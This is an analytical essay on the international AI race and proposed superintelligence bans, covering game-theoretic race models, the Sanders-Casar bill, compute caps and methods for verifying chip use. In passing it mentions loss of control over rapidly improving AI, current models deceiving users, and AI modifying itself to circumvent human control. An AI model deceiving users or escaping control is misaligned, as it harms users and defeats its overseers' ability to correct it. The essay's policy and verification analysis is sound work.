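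If the project survived, its builders might lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they think the assumption of a decisive advantage makes it more likely. Other states could probably keep up with gradual progress, so an advantage over every existing army and AI system implies a very rapid leap in ability. That would leave engineers hardly any time to develop new methods of control. Even if the builders kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow their own government, so the United States might win the race but cease to be a democracy.

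Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if its rival is more than one-in-nine likely to do the same. They infer that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice, and that states would need little enforcement.

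This is too optimistic, because the result depends on how bad it is to lose. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a state which cares only about survival would see being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case, just like human extinction. If losing also scores −4 in the worked example, a state in the middle row needs to be 79% confident that its rival will hold back, instead of 26%. The bottom row no longer supports unconditional restraint, because a state that holds back while its rival races is now certain to get −4. States that are terrified of domination have good reason to want a ban, but they will demand much better proof that others are keeping it.

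In another of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. So it goes ahead. An agreement would change this decision only if it convinced the United States that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%.

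### Leaders, laggards and what they know about each other

Real rivals are rarely evenly matched, and Roussel and colleagues include the size of the leader's advantage in their model. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner has raced and no risk if it has paused. They then ask how bad a catastrophe has to be, relative to the value of a safe win, before states prefer to pause.

Suppose two states are exactly level, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure that superintelligence can be built. According to the model's formulas, they race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A smaller prize for winning lowers both thresholds, and so does greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, because racing is then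 less likely to succeed.

When one state has a clear lead, it may pause because it fears catastrophe and expects to stay ahead, while the laggard races because this is its best chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". It resembles what the American Enterprise Institute fears would happen if America halted. The state that is behind could therefore be more reluctant to accept a ban.

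The "pause" in this model is less strict than the ban Scher and colleagues propose. When both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, and does so safely. A ban lasting decades would delay or cancel that prize, so the thresholds for accepting one would probably be higher. Roussel and colleagues also expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more competitors.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors give up once they are racing. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams.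 No team can decline to race, so the model cannot show whether a ban would hold.

Enmity makes the race more dangerous, and so do extra teams in most cases. The race is safer if skill matters more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, more information can make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows its rival is close will sacrifice safety to stay ahead. For two completely hostile teams with μ at 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither knows anyone's skill, including its own. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own skill and 42% if both levels are public. With five such teams, the risk is 60% even if none of them knows any team's skill.

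Inspections that revealed how near each state was to AGI could make a race more reckless if the ban later broke down, which complicates the usual demand for openness between rivals. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a state was obeying the rules without disclosing how capable its developers were. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements. In their model, public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little.

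### The case for racing

The case for racing is strongest if one doubts that a rival would really stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in his influential 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage and thought China could still win. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". An authoritarian state with such an advantage could end free elections far beyond its borders and make its rule permanent. If a treaty cannot rule this out, a democratic government may reasonably prefer the risks of racing to the risk of being deceived.

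A lead can also make AI safer. A developer can spend several months testing a dangerous system if it is a year ahead, but not if it is a week ahead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows it has a large lead takes more precautions. Someone who believes a race is unavoidable could therefore want the more careful side to be as far ahead as possible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they set out other arguments for it besides the claim that restraint would delay AGI's benefits. Research on controlling AI may depend on advanced AI, both because weak systems make poor test subjects and because strong ones could do some of the research. If AI systems begin to improve AI, each generation could also help build the next one faster, and a small lead might become decisive before anyone could catch up.

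The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers. She thinks the greatest danger is the period before AGI arrives, when governments know something transformative is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962 while similarly unsure of each other. A faster transition to AGI would shorten the period of uncertainty. AGI might then help governments simulate how a blockade or sanctions would escalate, and rivals who used similar simulations would be less likely to misread each other.

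Kreps adds the condition that governments must be able to follow each other's progress, for instance through published test results and estimates of the compute in use. Much of her argument depends on this condition, but states could adopt the same measures while moving slowly or not at all. She also admits that a state which opened up while its rival kept secrets could put itself at a disadvantage. Speed itself would end the uncertainty sooner, but perhaps by showing one side that it was about to lose, which could be the most dangerous moment.

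Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that the danger of AI comes from fast competition. In 2023, companies sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically reported giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. But the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so, which suggests that the companies expected competition to weaken their standards.

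### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the advocates of racing by appealing to national self-interest. They think racing increases several separate dangers, and that learning to control AI would remove only one of them. People could still use obedient AI to seize power, and rivals could still go to war to avoid defeat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would also make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war. AI that could locate an enemy's missiles and submarines would make nuclear powers quicker to act on a false alarm.

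They also dispute that faster development helps safety research. If AI advances twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Many safety tests are useful only if someone can halt development when a system fails, which a state determined to win will find very hard. Laws and international agreements also take time, and better software cannot speed up all of the politics. This reply is convincing as long as slowing down does not hand the lead to someone less careful.

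Their payoff tables show how much depends on that qualification. They begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. To reflect the dangers of a race, they lower each state's payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Each state is still tempted to race alone, because it would get 4 rather than 3. They then lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, arguing that winning may not bring a decisive advantage, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

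Strictly speaking, they are right, but in the final table a state still never does worse by racing, and it does better if its rival races. The table favours restraint only if one lowers the lone racer's payoff a little further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying heavily on the exact numbers, and they leave out the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than defeat. Including it could shift the result towards restraint, as a higher q does in the worked example.

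They also argue that a state's decision to race can persuade its rival to race, an effect that a table of simultaneous choices cannot capture. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many advanced models were openly available. On this view, a government that started racing because it thought a race was inevitable could cause the race it feared. They decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. Aschenbrenner's supporters worry about that situation most, so the disagreement is largely about whether a rival's choice can still be influenced, through agreements or, more riskily, through threats of sabotage.

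### Would the winner gain a decisive advantage?

Much of the incentive to race comes from the belief that the winner could dominate everyone else. If winning were worth 0.7 in the worked example instead of 1, a state would stop gaining from racing alone at a risk of about 4% instead of 10%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would be enough to overwhelm a rival. AI may improve in many small steps, so that a system at step 30 could overwhelm a rival at step 15 but not one at step 29. Even a much better AI would need factories to turn its designs into weapons. Competitors can also catch up cheaply by training their own models on a leader's outputs, or by stealing the leader's model. In 2025 no major AI company could reliably prevent theft by a determined state. A rival that saw defeat coming might also sabotage the leader's data centres.

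Nuclear weapons would be another obstacle. James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could give a country a reliable first strike or a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep key systems disconnected from networks, while the attacker could never test its whole plan beforehand. A country might become far richer and better armed through AGI and still not dare to invade a nuclear-armed rival.

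A decisive advantage is still possible. AI that rapidly improved itself might open a large gap before competitors could respond, and it might also make the leader's computers much harder to break into. But Katzke and Futerman point out, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, that such rapid improvement would also be the hardest kind to control. People who expect a sudden leap to bring enormous power should therefore also expect a high risk of catastrophe. Gradual progress would probably be less dangerous, but it would also give states less reason to race.

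Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do. A government could still attack if it wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

A ban would weaken some of the reasons to doubt that a winner could dominate, because a violator might get from step 15 to step 30 before its rivals restarted. Those rivals could still steal its model or attack its data centres, but only after finding the project.

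## Drawing the legal line and keeping it in place

In models of an AI race, racing and holding back are usually two distinct choices, but the drafters of a ban have to decide where one ends and the other begins. The law could define forbidden AI by what a system can do, how much compute was used to train it, or what its developers were trying to build. Each definition leaves some dangerous work legal, and developers who want to get as close as possible to AGI will concentrate on that work. A compute cap also becomes less effective over time, because better methods produce more capable systems from the same amount of compute.

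### Defining AI by what it can do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence in the United States. It defines superintelligence as any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026).

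*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, covered systems that match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The final bill raised the threshold to systems that exceed human performance in most domains, according to their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that equalled people without surpassing them, which many would call AGI, would meet the first definition but not necessarily the second. The first might also have outlawed chatbots already on sale, since these match an ordinary person at a broad range of tasks. Neither version settles Aguirre's question of which humans and which abilities should count.

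Regulators can usually apply such a test only once the system exists, and by then it may be too late. A developer could also stop just short of the line by building a system that far outperforms people at programming and AI research but is poor at enough other things to stay below the "most domains" threshold. That system could be what someone needs to build a superintelligence quickly. A developer might also remove a skill that a little extra training would restore. The phrase about easy modification in the early summary would have covered this, but the press release does not include it.

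Drafters can make this kind of definition harder to evade by making it vaguer. An earlier American bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, covers AI that could "potentially" become able to modify its own functions in ways that could "plausibly" circumvent human control. For almost any advanced system, a regulator and a developer could disagree in good faith about whether it fits that description.

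The Sanders bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", to catch dangerous systems earlier. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of them, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Regulators can test for these more easily than for superiority in most domains. But today's models already deceive their users at times, so the bill, read literally, could forbid much existing AI. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all systems.

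The penalties make the vagueness more serious. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and that the government could seize intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. The sponsors compare these prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. Such penalties would keep cautious companies well away from an unclear line, and the sponsors may want that. But American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to follow.

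The bill would direct the United States to seek a worldwide ban through agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would pursue the agreements with the State Department. American developers would have to stop in the meantime. Casar said some people in the technology industry objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Their objection is reasonable if the nearest Chinese company is only six or seven months behind.

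The bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It was still in committee when Tom's Guide reported on it that autumn, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

### Capping the compute

The Sanders bill uses a compute threshold for its temporary pause. According to Stan, the sponsors define "advanced AI" as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Work on these systems would stop immediately and could resume once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell them. Neither condition for ending the pause requires that anyone know how to control advanced AI. A president could try to shorten the pause by hiring staff quickly and issuing lenient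 rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement relies much more on compute and sets a lower limit. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the agreement would prevent companies from repeating work they have already done. Both models fall below the threshold in the Sanders bill. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

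The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, an amount that depends on physics. No equivalent is known for superintelligence, so a FLOP limit is a guess about where the danger begins.

The threshold is still the easiest of these rules to obey and enforce. Before starting a training run, a developer can work out whether it will be legal, and inspectors do not have to judge how capable the resulting model is. The threshold also does not affect most users of AI, since training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive chips.

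The disadvantage is that compute can be a poor measure of danger. A developer may train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. It could also connect several specialised models, each below the limit, into one system. A cap may also forbid a harmless large model. Companies would probably train up to the limit, much as Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the American export thresholds.

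### Banning the research

A ban could instead forbid people to work towards AGI, whatever hardware they use. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the blogger tsvibt suggests making it illegal to write an AGI, to conspire to write one, or to pay someone whose job description explicitly includes making one. The blogger claims no expertise in policy but makes the good point that such a law could slow research even if people could physically evade it. Researchers generally want to publish their work and want society to approve of it, so many would probably choose another subject if the FBI had a mandate to investigate attempts to build AGI.

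The crime would be hard to define, but courts already deal with crimes that depend on a person's state of mind. To convict someone of murder, they have to decide whether the killer meant to kill and whether the killer reasonably feared for their own life. The police would presumably not allow a company whose stated aim was to build a nuclear bomb to hire engineers, even if it had so far done only mathematics on a whiteboard.

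But few AGI projects would be so candid. As tsvibt notes, developers might claim, some of them sincerely, to be building a general scientific assistant that is good at thinking but bad at acting on its own. Laws against research may work better on professionals than on the public. Tsvibt contrasts hacking laws, which presumably have some effect, with software piracy, which persists. A state that secretly wanted AGI would not enforce the law against its own laboratory.

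Scher and colleagues therefore combine their compute limits with a ban on some research. The ban would probably cover methods for training one large model on many small, scattered groups of chips, because these would make cheating harder to detect. The group describes the restrictions as narrow, but keeping them narrow may be difficult. A more efficient way to train a medical model will often work for a general-purpose model too. A strict rule could therefore halt useful medical research, while a loose one would let developers keep improving forbidden AI by presenting the work as something else.

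A research ban would also restrict what people may investigate and publish, while a cap on large training runs mostly would not. In the United States, a research ban would face a constitutional challenge because courts have held that the First Amendment can protect computer code as speech.

### How a fixed cap wears away

Supporters of a compute cap have a strong reason to accept these difficulties. Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so they need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and efficiency triples every year. After five years, a training run at the cap achieves what would have taken 3^5 = 243 times as much compute at the start. To hold ability at its original level, regulators would have to lower the cap to 10^25 ÷ 243, or about 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

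Tripling is close to the usual estimate, but the uncertainty is large. Ho and colleagues (2024), whom Scher and colleagues cite on this point, studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, the compute needed would fall about 20-fold at the slow end of that range and about 4,000-fold at the fast end.

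| Time for the compute needed to halve | What a 10^25 cap permits after five years | Cap that would hold ability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | about 20 times as much | 5 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | about 180 times as much | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| 7.6 months (tripling each year) | 243 times as much | 4 × 10^22 |
| 5 months | about 4,100 times as much | 2.4 × 10^21 |

The same arithmetic applies to the MIRI agreement. If efficiency tripled each year and nobody changed the thresholds, then after a little over four years developers could achieve with 10^22 FLOP, without needing permission, what the absolute limit of 10^24 FLOP allowed at the start. Scher and colleagues expect AI trained at their limit to become more capable, potentially much more so, even before an agreement takes effect.

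The proposed agreements would allow the parties to change the thresholds later, and Miotti's draft treaty requires a review every year. To keep up with a yearly tripling, each annual review would have to cut the cap by two-thirds. This would be politically awkward, because universities and companies with no interest in AGI would find that work they did last year had become illegal. In the MIRI agreement, the Executive Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could make the cap less effective over time by refusing to lower it.

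Regulators would also have to know how fast efficiency was improving. The developers with the best methods would have a reason to keep them secret, and a violator would hide its improvements. It might be safer to lower the cap on a fixed schedule unless the parties agreed otherwise, so that delays in negotiation made the rule stricter rather than looser. The schedule could easily be wrong, but a state that wanted a higher cap would have to argue for one.

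The figures from Ho and colleagues mostly concern the efficiency of a model's initial training. Developers can then improve the model with additional training, called post-training, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. If the law counted only the new compute, a company could download gpt-oss-120B, which took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and add nearly 10^24 more under a 10^24 limit. A sensible cap would have to count the compute a model inherits, or limit post-training separately. It would also have to count the compute behind any larger model whose outputs the developer used.

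Developers can also spend more compute when they run a model, which a limit on training does not prevent. They can let the model work on a question for longer, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. Repeated attempts work well for tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and some mathematics. The developer can then train the model on its successful attempts, so that it needs fewer next time.

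Aguirre's plan covers part of this problem because it also caps the speed at which a model may run. But companies that serve millions of customers legitimately use a great deal of compute to run models, and inspectors could not tell from the total whether it went to customers' questions or to one very difficult research project. They would need to know more about what the chips were doing.

### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

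If the cap has to keep falling, inspectors will have to watch more and more people. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 3,200 of them three months. If efficiency triples every year, a cap set at 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 after five years, and 13 chips could complete a run of that size in three months. A regulator who began by supervising large data centres would then be looking for groups of chips that fit in a cupboard, and after a little more than seven years, for single chips.

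The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a pause would eventually fail unless governments created something like a worldwide police state. He did not claim that supporters of a pause want a police state. He accepted that one might be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think anyone had shown that it was. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that the global government needed to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she regarded as an existential catastrophe in itself.

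This objection is a version of the regress. Each cut to the cap puts more people under surveillance, including many who never wanted to build AGI, and gives them a reason to evade it. They might hide chips just to protect their privacy or an ordinary business.

One reply is that a ban on research would slow the fall in the necessary cap. Efficiency improves because thousands of well-paid people work on it and have the chips to test their ideas. If the work became illegal and investors left, efficiency would probably improve much more slowly. If it rose by 20% a year instead of tripling, the cap would take 30 years rather than five to fall to 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and it would be about 44 years rather than seven before a single H100 could do the forbidden run in three months. If the ban only halved the pace, so that efficiency tripled every two years, these points would come after 10 and 15 years.

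Nobody knows which of these figures is more accurate. The research ban would leave some sources of progress, such as permitted work on narrow AI and the unpublished methods that AI companies already have. Existing AI systems can also do some of the research, so a secret project might need fewer people than it would have a few years ago. But developers often need large experiments to test a new method, and the compute cap would make those illegal too.

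Supporters of a ban can also point to technologies that governments have held back by ordinary means. American utilities did not start building any new nuclear reactors between the late 1970s and 2013, partly because regulation had made reactors so expensive, and the government did not have to put physicists under surveillance. The example shows that research and investment can largely stop without a police state, but a reactor is far easier to find than a dozen chips. Other countries also kept building reactors, which did not matter to American regulators the way AGI development abroad would matter under a ban.

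The calculation may exaggerate the problem because it assumes that regulators must hold AI at the level that 10^25 FLOP can produce today. If superintelligence needed a thousand times as much compute, they could let the permitted level rise. This would give them about six more years if efficiency tripled annually, or 38 more if it rose by 20% a year. However, they would have to know where the danger began. Nobody knows this, so Scher and colleagues chose a low limit.

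The other common reply is that a ban need not last forever, since both the Future of Life Institute and the MIRI group would lift theirs once developers could build superintelligence safely. If that took ten years, governments might never have to search for individual chips. Barnett accepted that existing institutions could perhaps sustain a pause of about 50 years and that the real difficulty was sustaining a much longer one.

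This reply depends on the first. Without an effective research ban, scientists would have roughly five to seven years to learn how to control superintelligence before the surveillance became very intrusive. If a ban cut efficiency gains to 20% a year, they might have several decades, about as long as Scher and colleagues think the halt could last. If they had not succeeded by then, governments would have to choose between watching almost everyone who owned a powerful computer and letting the ban lapse. Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian government than their agreement does, since governments could use advanced AI for mass surveillance. The Sanders bill makes its ban on superintelligence permanent, so its supporters can rely on an end condition only if they expect a later Congress to repeal it.

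## Checking declared chips and data centres

A compute cap can reassure rival states only if each can confirm that the others are obeying it. Inspectors could begin with declared data centres, since they know where these are and can enter them. But chips running a forbidden training job look just like chips processing customers' queries. Inspectors would therefore have to count the chips, monitor them, identify the kind of job they were running, check samples of that work, and resolve any discrepancies.

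Two surveys describe most of the methods inspectors could use. Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI agreement, co-wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a RAND working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews. Both assume that the state under inspection may be determined to cheat. Scher and Thiergart imagine a government that spends billions of dollars on a forbidden project and perhaps billions more on deceiving the inspectors. They want verification to make cheating far harder, for example by stretching a forbidden training run to more than a hundred times its normal length, though they think weaker measures could still help in combination.

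Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into confirming four claims: that a state has accurately described the work its declared chips did, that this work is legal, that the chips did no other large jobs, and that the state has no large hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will look for the claim that inspectors check least well. For example, perfect records of what 80% of the chips did would prove little if nobody knew what the other 20% were doing.

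### Gathering and counting the chips

Under the MIRI agreement, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, the speed used in the previous section, 16 chips would take about 18 days to complete a run of 10^22 FLOP, the level above which the agreement requires approval. Scher and colleagues put this at around a week, which implies faster chips. A run at the hard limit of 10^24 FLOP would take a hundred times as long. Owners could keep smaller groups of chips outside declared facilities, but could not network them into a larger cluster or move them between sites to avoid monitoring.

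Each state would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters and submit a register of them. The register would list where the chips were, their type and number, any serial numbers, and how they were connected. The state would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, so that inspectors could approve the transfer and watch it. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that a government could not report working chips as broken and keep using them.

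The inspectors would then visit, check the chips against the register, and install cameras and seals to make sure no chips were added or removed between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", with the drawbacks that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Ordinary serial numbers are too easy to forge, so inspectors would eventually want chips with an identity that nobody could copy. A successful count proves that the declared chips are present, but does not show what they are computing.

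Inspectors would need fewer cameras and visits if the chips were gathered in a few large sites rather than hundreds of small ones, and they could ask a state to merge its sites if there were too many to monitor. The agreement also asks states to keep other computers out of these buildings where possible, because their electricity use would make it harder to measure what the AI chips were doing.

Concentrating chips in a few known places also affects breakout time. Scher and colleagues argue that this makes the chips easier to disable, and that this prospect would deter a state from breaking the agreement openly. But a state that expelled the inspectors would have a large, working cluster. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about three days, and one of 10^26 in a month. A monitored cluster would give some warning of misuse, like the sealed chip reserve discussed earlier,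 but the warning could be very short. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

### Telling training from permitted use

Since companies could still run existing models, inspectors would first need to distinguish inference from training. They could read the code. Scher and Thiergart point out that this needs hardly any new technology, but it would expose some of the most valuable secrets a company or government has. Other methods rely on what inspectors can observe from outside.

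One of these limits how much data the chips can exchange. In a large training run, thousands of chips keep sending each other the corrections they calculate for the model's weights. Chips that answer questions in text need fast connections only within a small group. An operator could therefore divide its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to everything else. Inspectors would check the wiring and use cameras to make sure nobody changed it. Without seeing any code, they could then conclude that the pods were not efficiently sharing a large training run.

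This would not show what each pod was doing. It might also make some permitted work impractical, such as generating video, and it would become less reliable if developers found ways to train with less communication. A single pod of 128 H100s could also finish a 10^24 FLOP training run, which the MIRI agreement forbids, in about seven and a half months. It could reach 10^23 FLOP, the agreement's separate limit on further training of older models, in about three weeks. Pods of this size would therefore suit a much higher cap, and inspectors enforcing the MIRI agreement would need smaller pods or additional checks.

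Inspectors could also measure the power that chips draw. Training usually keeps chips busier than inference does, because when a model produces text word by word, the chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. But Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training as inference with a modest loss of speed, perhaps 20%. They suggest that inspectors briefly read the code while the operator runs its usual permitted jobs, and record the power use as a baseline. Afterwards the inspectors would compare new measurements with the baseline, and ask to see the code again only if the pattern changed.

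Researchers have started to test this idea on real hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100. It cites a dataset of these measurements that includes training hidden within supposedly ordinary service to users, the case inspectors most need to recognise. But in a large data centre, inspectors would have to recognise it while faults, software updates and changing demand altered the power use of thousands of chips at once.

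Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification useful only as a supplement, because it is too coarse to confirm any of their four claims by itself. For example, it might show that a data centre was running a model, but not whether the model was legal.

### Recomputing samples of the work

Inspectors could check what the chips did by asking the operator for records and repeating part of the work. Yonadav Shavit proposed this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) as a way to enforce rules on AI training, and both surveys build on his proposal. During a training run, the operator would save copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with the code, data and settings. An inspector would pick a saved copy at random, repeat the next stretch of training, and check whether the result matched the next copy.

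If repeating part of a training run gave the declared result, the inspector would have good evidence that this part had happened as described. The records used for this check could also show what kind of model the operator had trained and on what data. The inspector would need far less computing power than the operator. Repeating 1% of a 10^24 FLOP run takes 10^22 FLOP, which 32 H100s could do in about nine days. The inspector could check inference in a similar way, by feeding a sample of questions to the declared model and comparing the answers.

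A match is not conclusive, because the same job can give slightly different numbers each time it runs. Inspectors would have to accept small differences, and an operator might try to forge records of a run that never happened. Researchers have proposed further tests to catch such forgeries, but Baker and colleagues still list detecting code and data designed to fool the check as an unsolved problem.

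An accurate record can still omit work that the operator chose not to record. Inspectors could therefore use compute accounting, which means adding up all the work they had confirmed and comparing it with what the chips could have done in the time available. The operator would pass if too little capacity was left over for a forbidden run. This is difficult because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 operations on paper might take 1.5 × 10^25 in practice. The inspectors would have to decide whether the extra operations were really repetition.

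Small accounting errors matter in large data centres. Suppose inspectors can account for 95% of the computation that 100,000 H100s could have done over three months. The other 5% would be about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 16 times the MIRI limit. A run at that limit would use about 0.3% of the chips' total capacity over the three months.

Baker and colleagues designed their approach for jobs that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. About 320 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three months, so the agreement forbids runs that are too small for these methods to detect reliably. A cap of 10^25 FLOP or more would be easier to verify. Efficiency gains make this problem worse because regulators must lower the cap in response, while the inspectors' margin of error stays the same.

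### Recording what enters and leaves

Inspectors could get more complete records by attaching network taps to the cables. A tap copies the data passing between chips or servers, so inspectors can check whether the traffic fits the work the operator declared. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips to make room for them. Taps between racks of servers would be easier to install but would miss traffic inside each rack.

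*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the taps at the boundary of the data centre instead. A device there would compute a hash of everything entering or leaving. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal its contents. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. Later, the inspectors could pick some of the hashes and require the operator to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the work and report whether it was as declared.

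Inspectors would only need to test a random sample of the records. If a fraction p of the records is false, testing k of them at random gives a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^k of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 tests would give a 96% chance of finding one, however many records there were in total. This assumes that testing a false record in the secure facility always reveals that it is false.

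To stop the results of undeclared work from getting out, the device would also remove ways to hide messages in ordinary traffic, such as in unused parts of the labels on data packets or in the packets' precise timing. This would be most effective against the transfer of whole models. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take over three years to leave through a hidden channel that carried 1,000 bytes per second. But a short, valuable result, such as a description of a better training method, could get out in seconds.

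Forbidden work could still happen inside the building, and people could carry results out unless guards and inspectors controlled what they took with them. Cankaya and colleagues leave this physical monitoring, and the problem of repeating the work exactly, to others. They have specified the device but not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost roughly as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts.

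### Chips that report on their own use

Inspectors would need fewer external devices if the chips themselves kept trustworthy records. Many advanced chips already have some of the necessary features. Secure boot is supposed to make a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could record each job and sign the record with a secret key. Confidential Computing lets several parties feed encrypted data into a program they have all approved, without seeing each other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

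Such features could give inspectors the clearest view of what chips compute, because they would not have to infer it from power use or network traffic. A stricter version would prevent the chips from running any job without a valid licence. That could stop forbidden work even in a hidden data centre, but it would also give whoever issued the licences power over another country's computers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also describe a milder arrangement in which the inspected state issues its own licences and inspectors can see each one.

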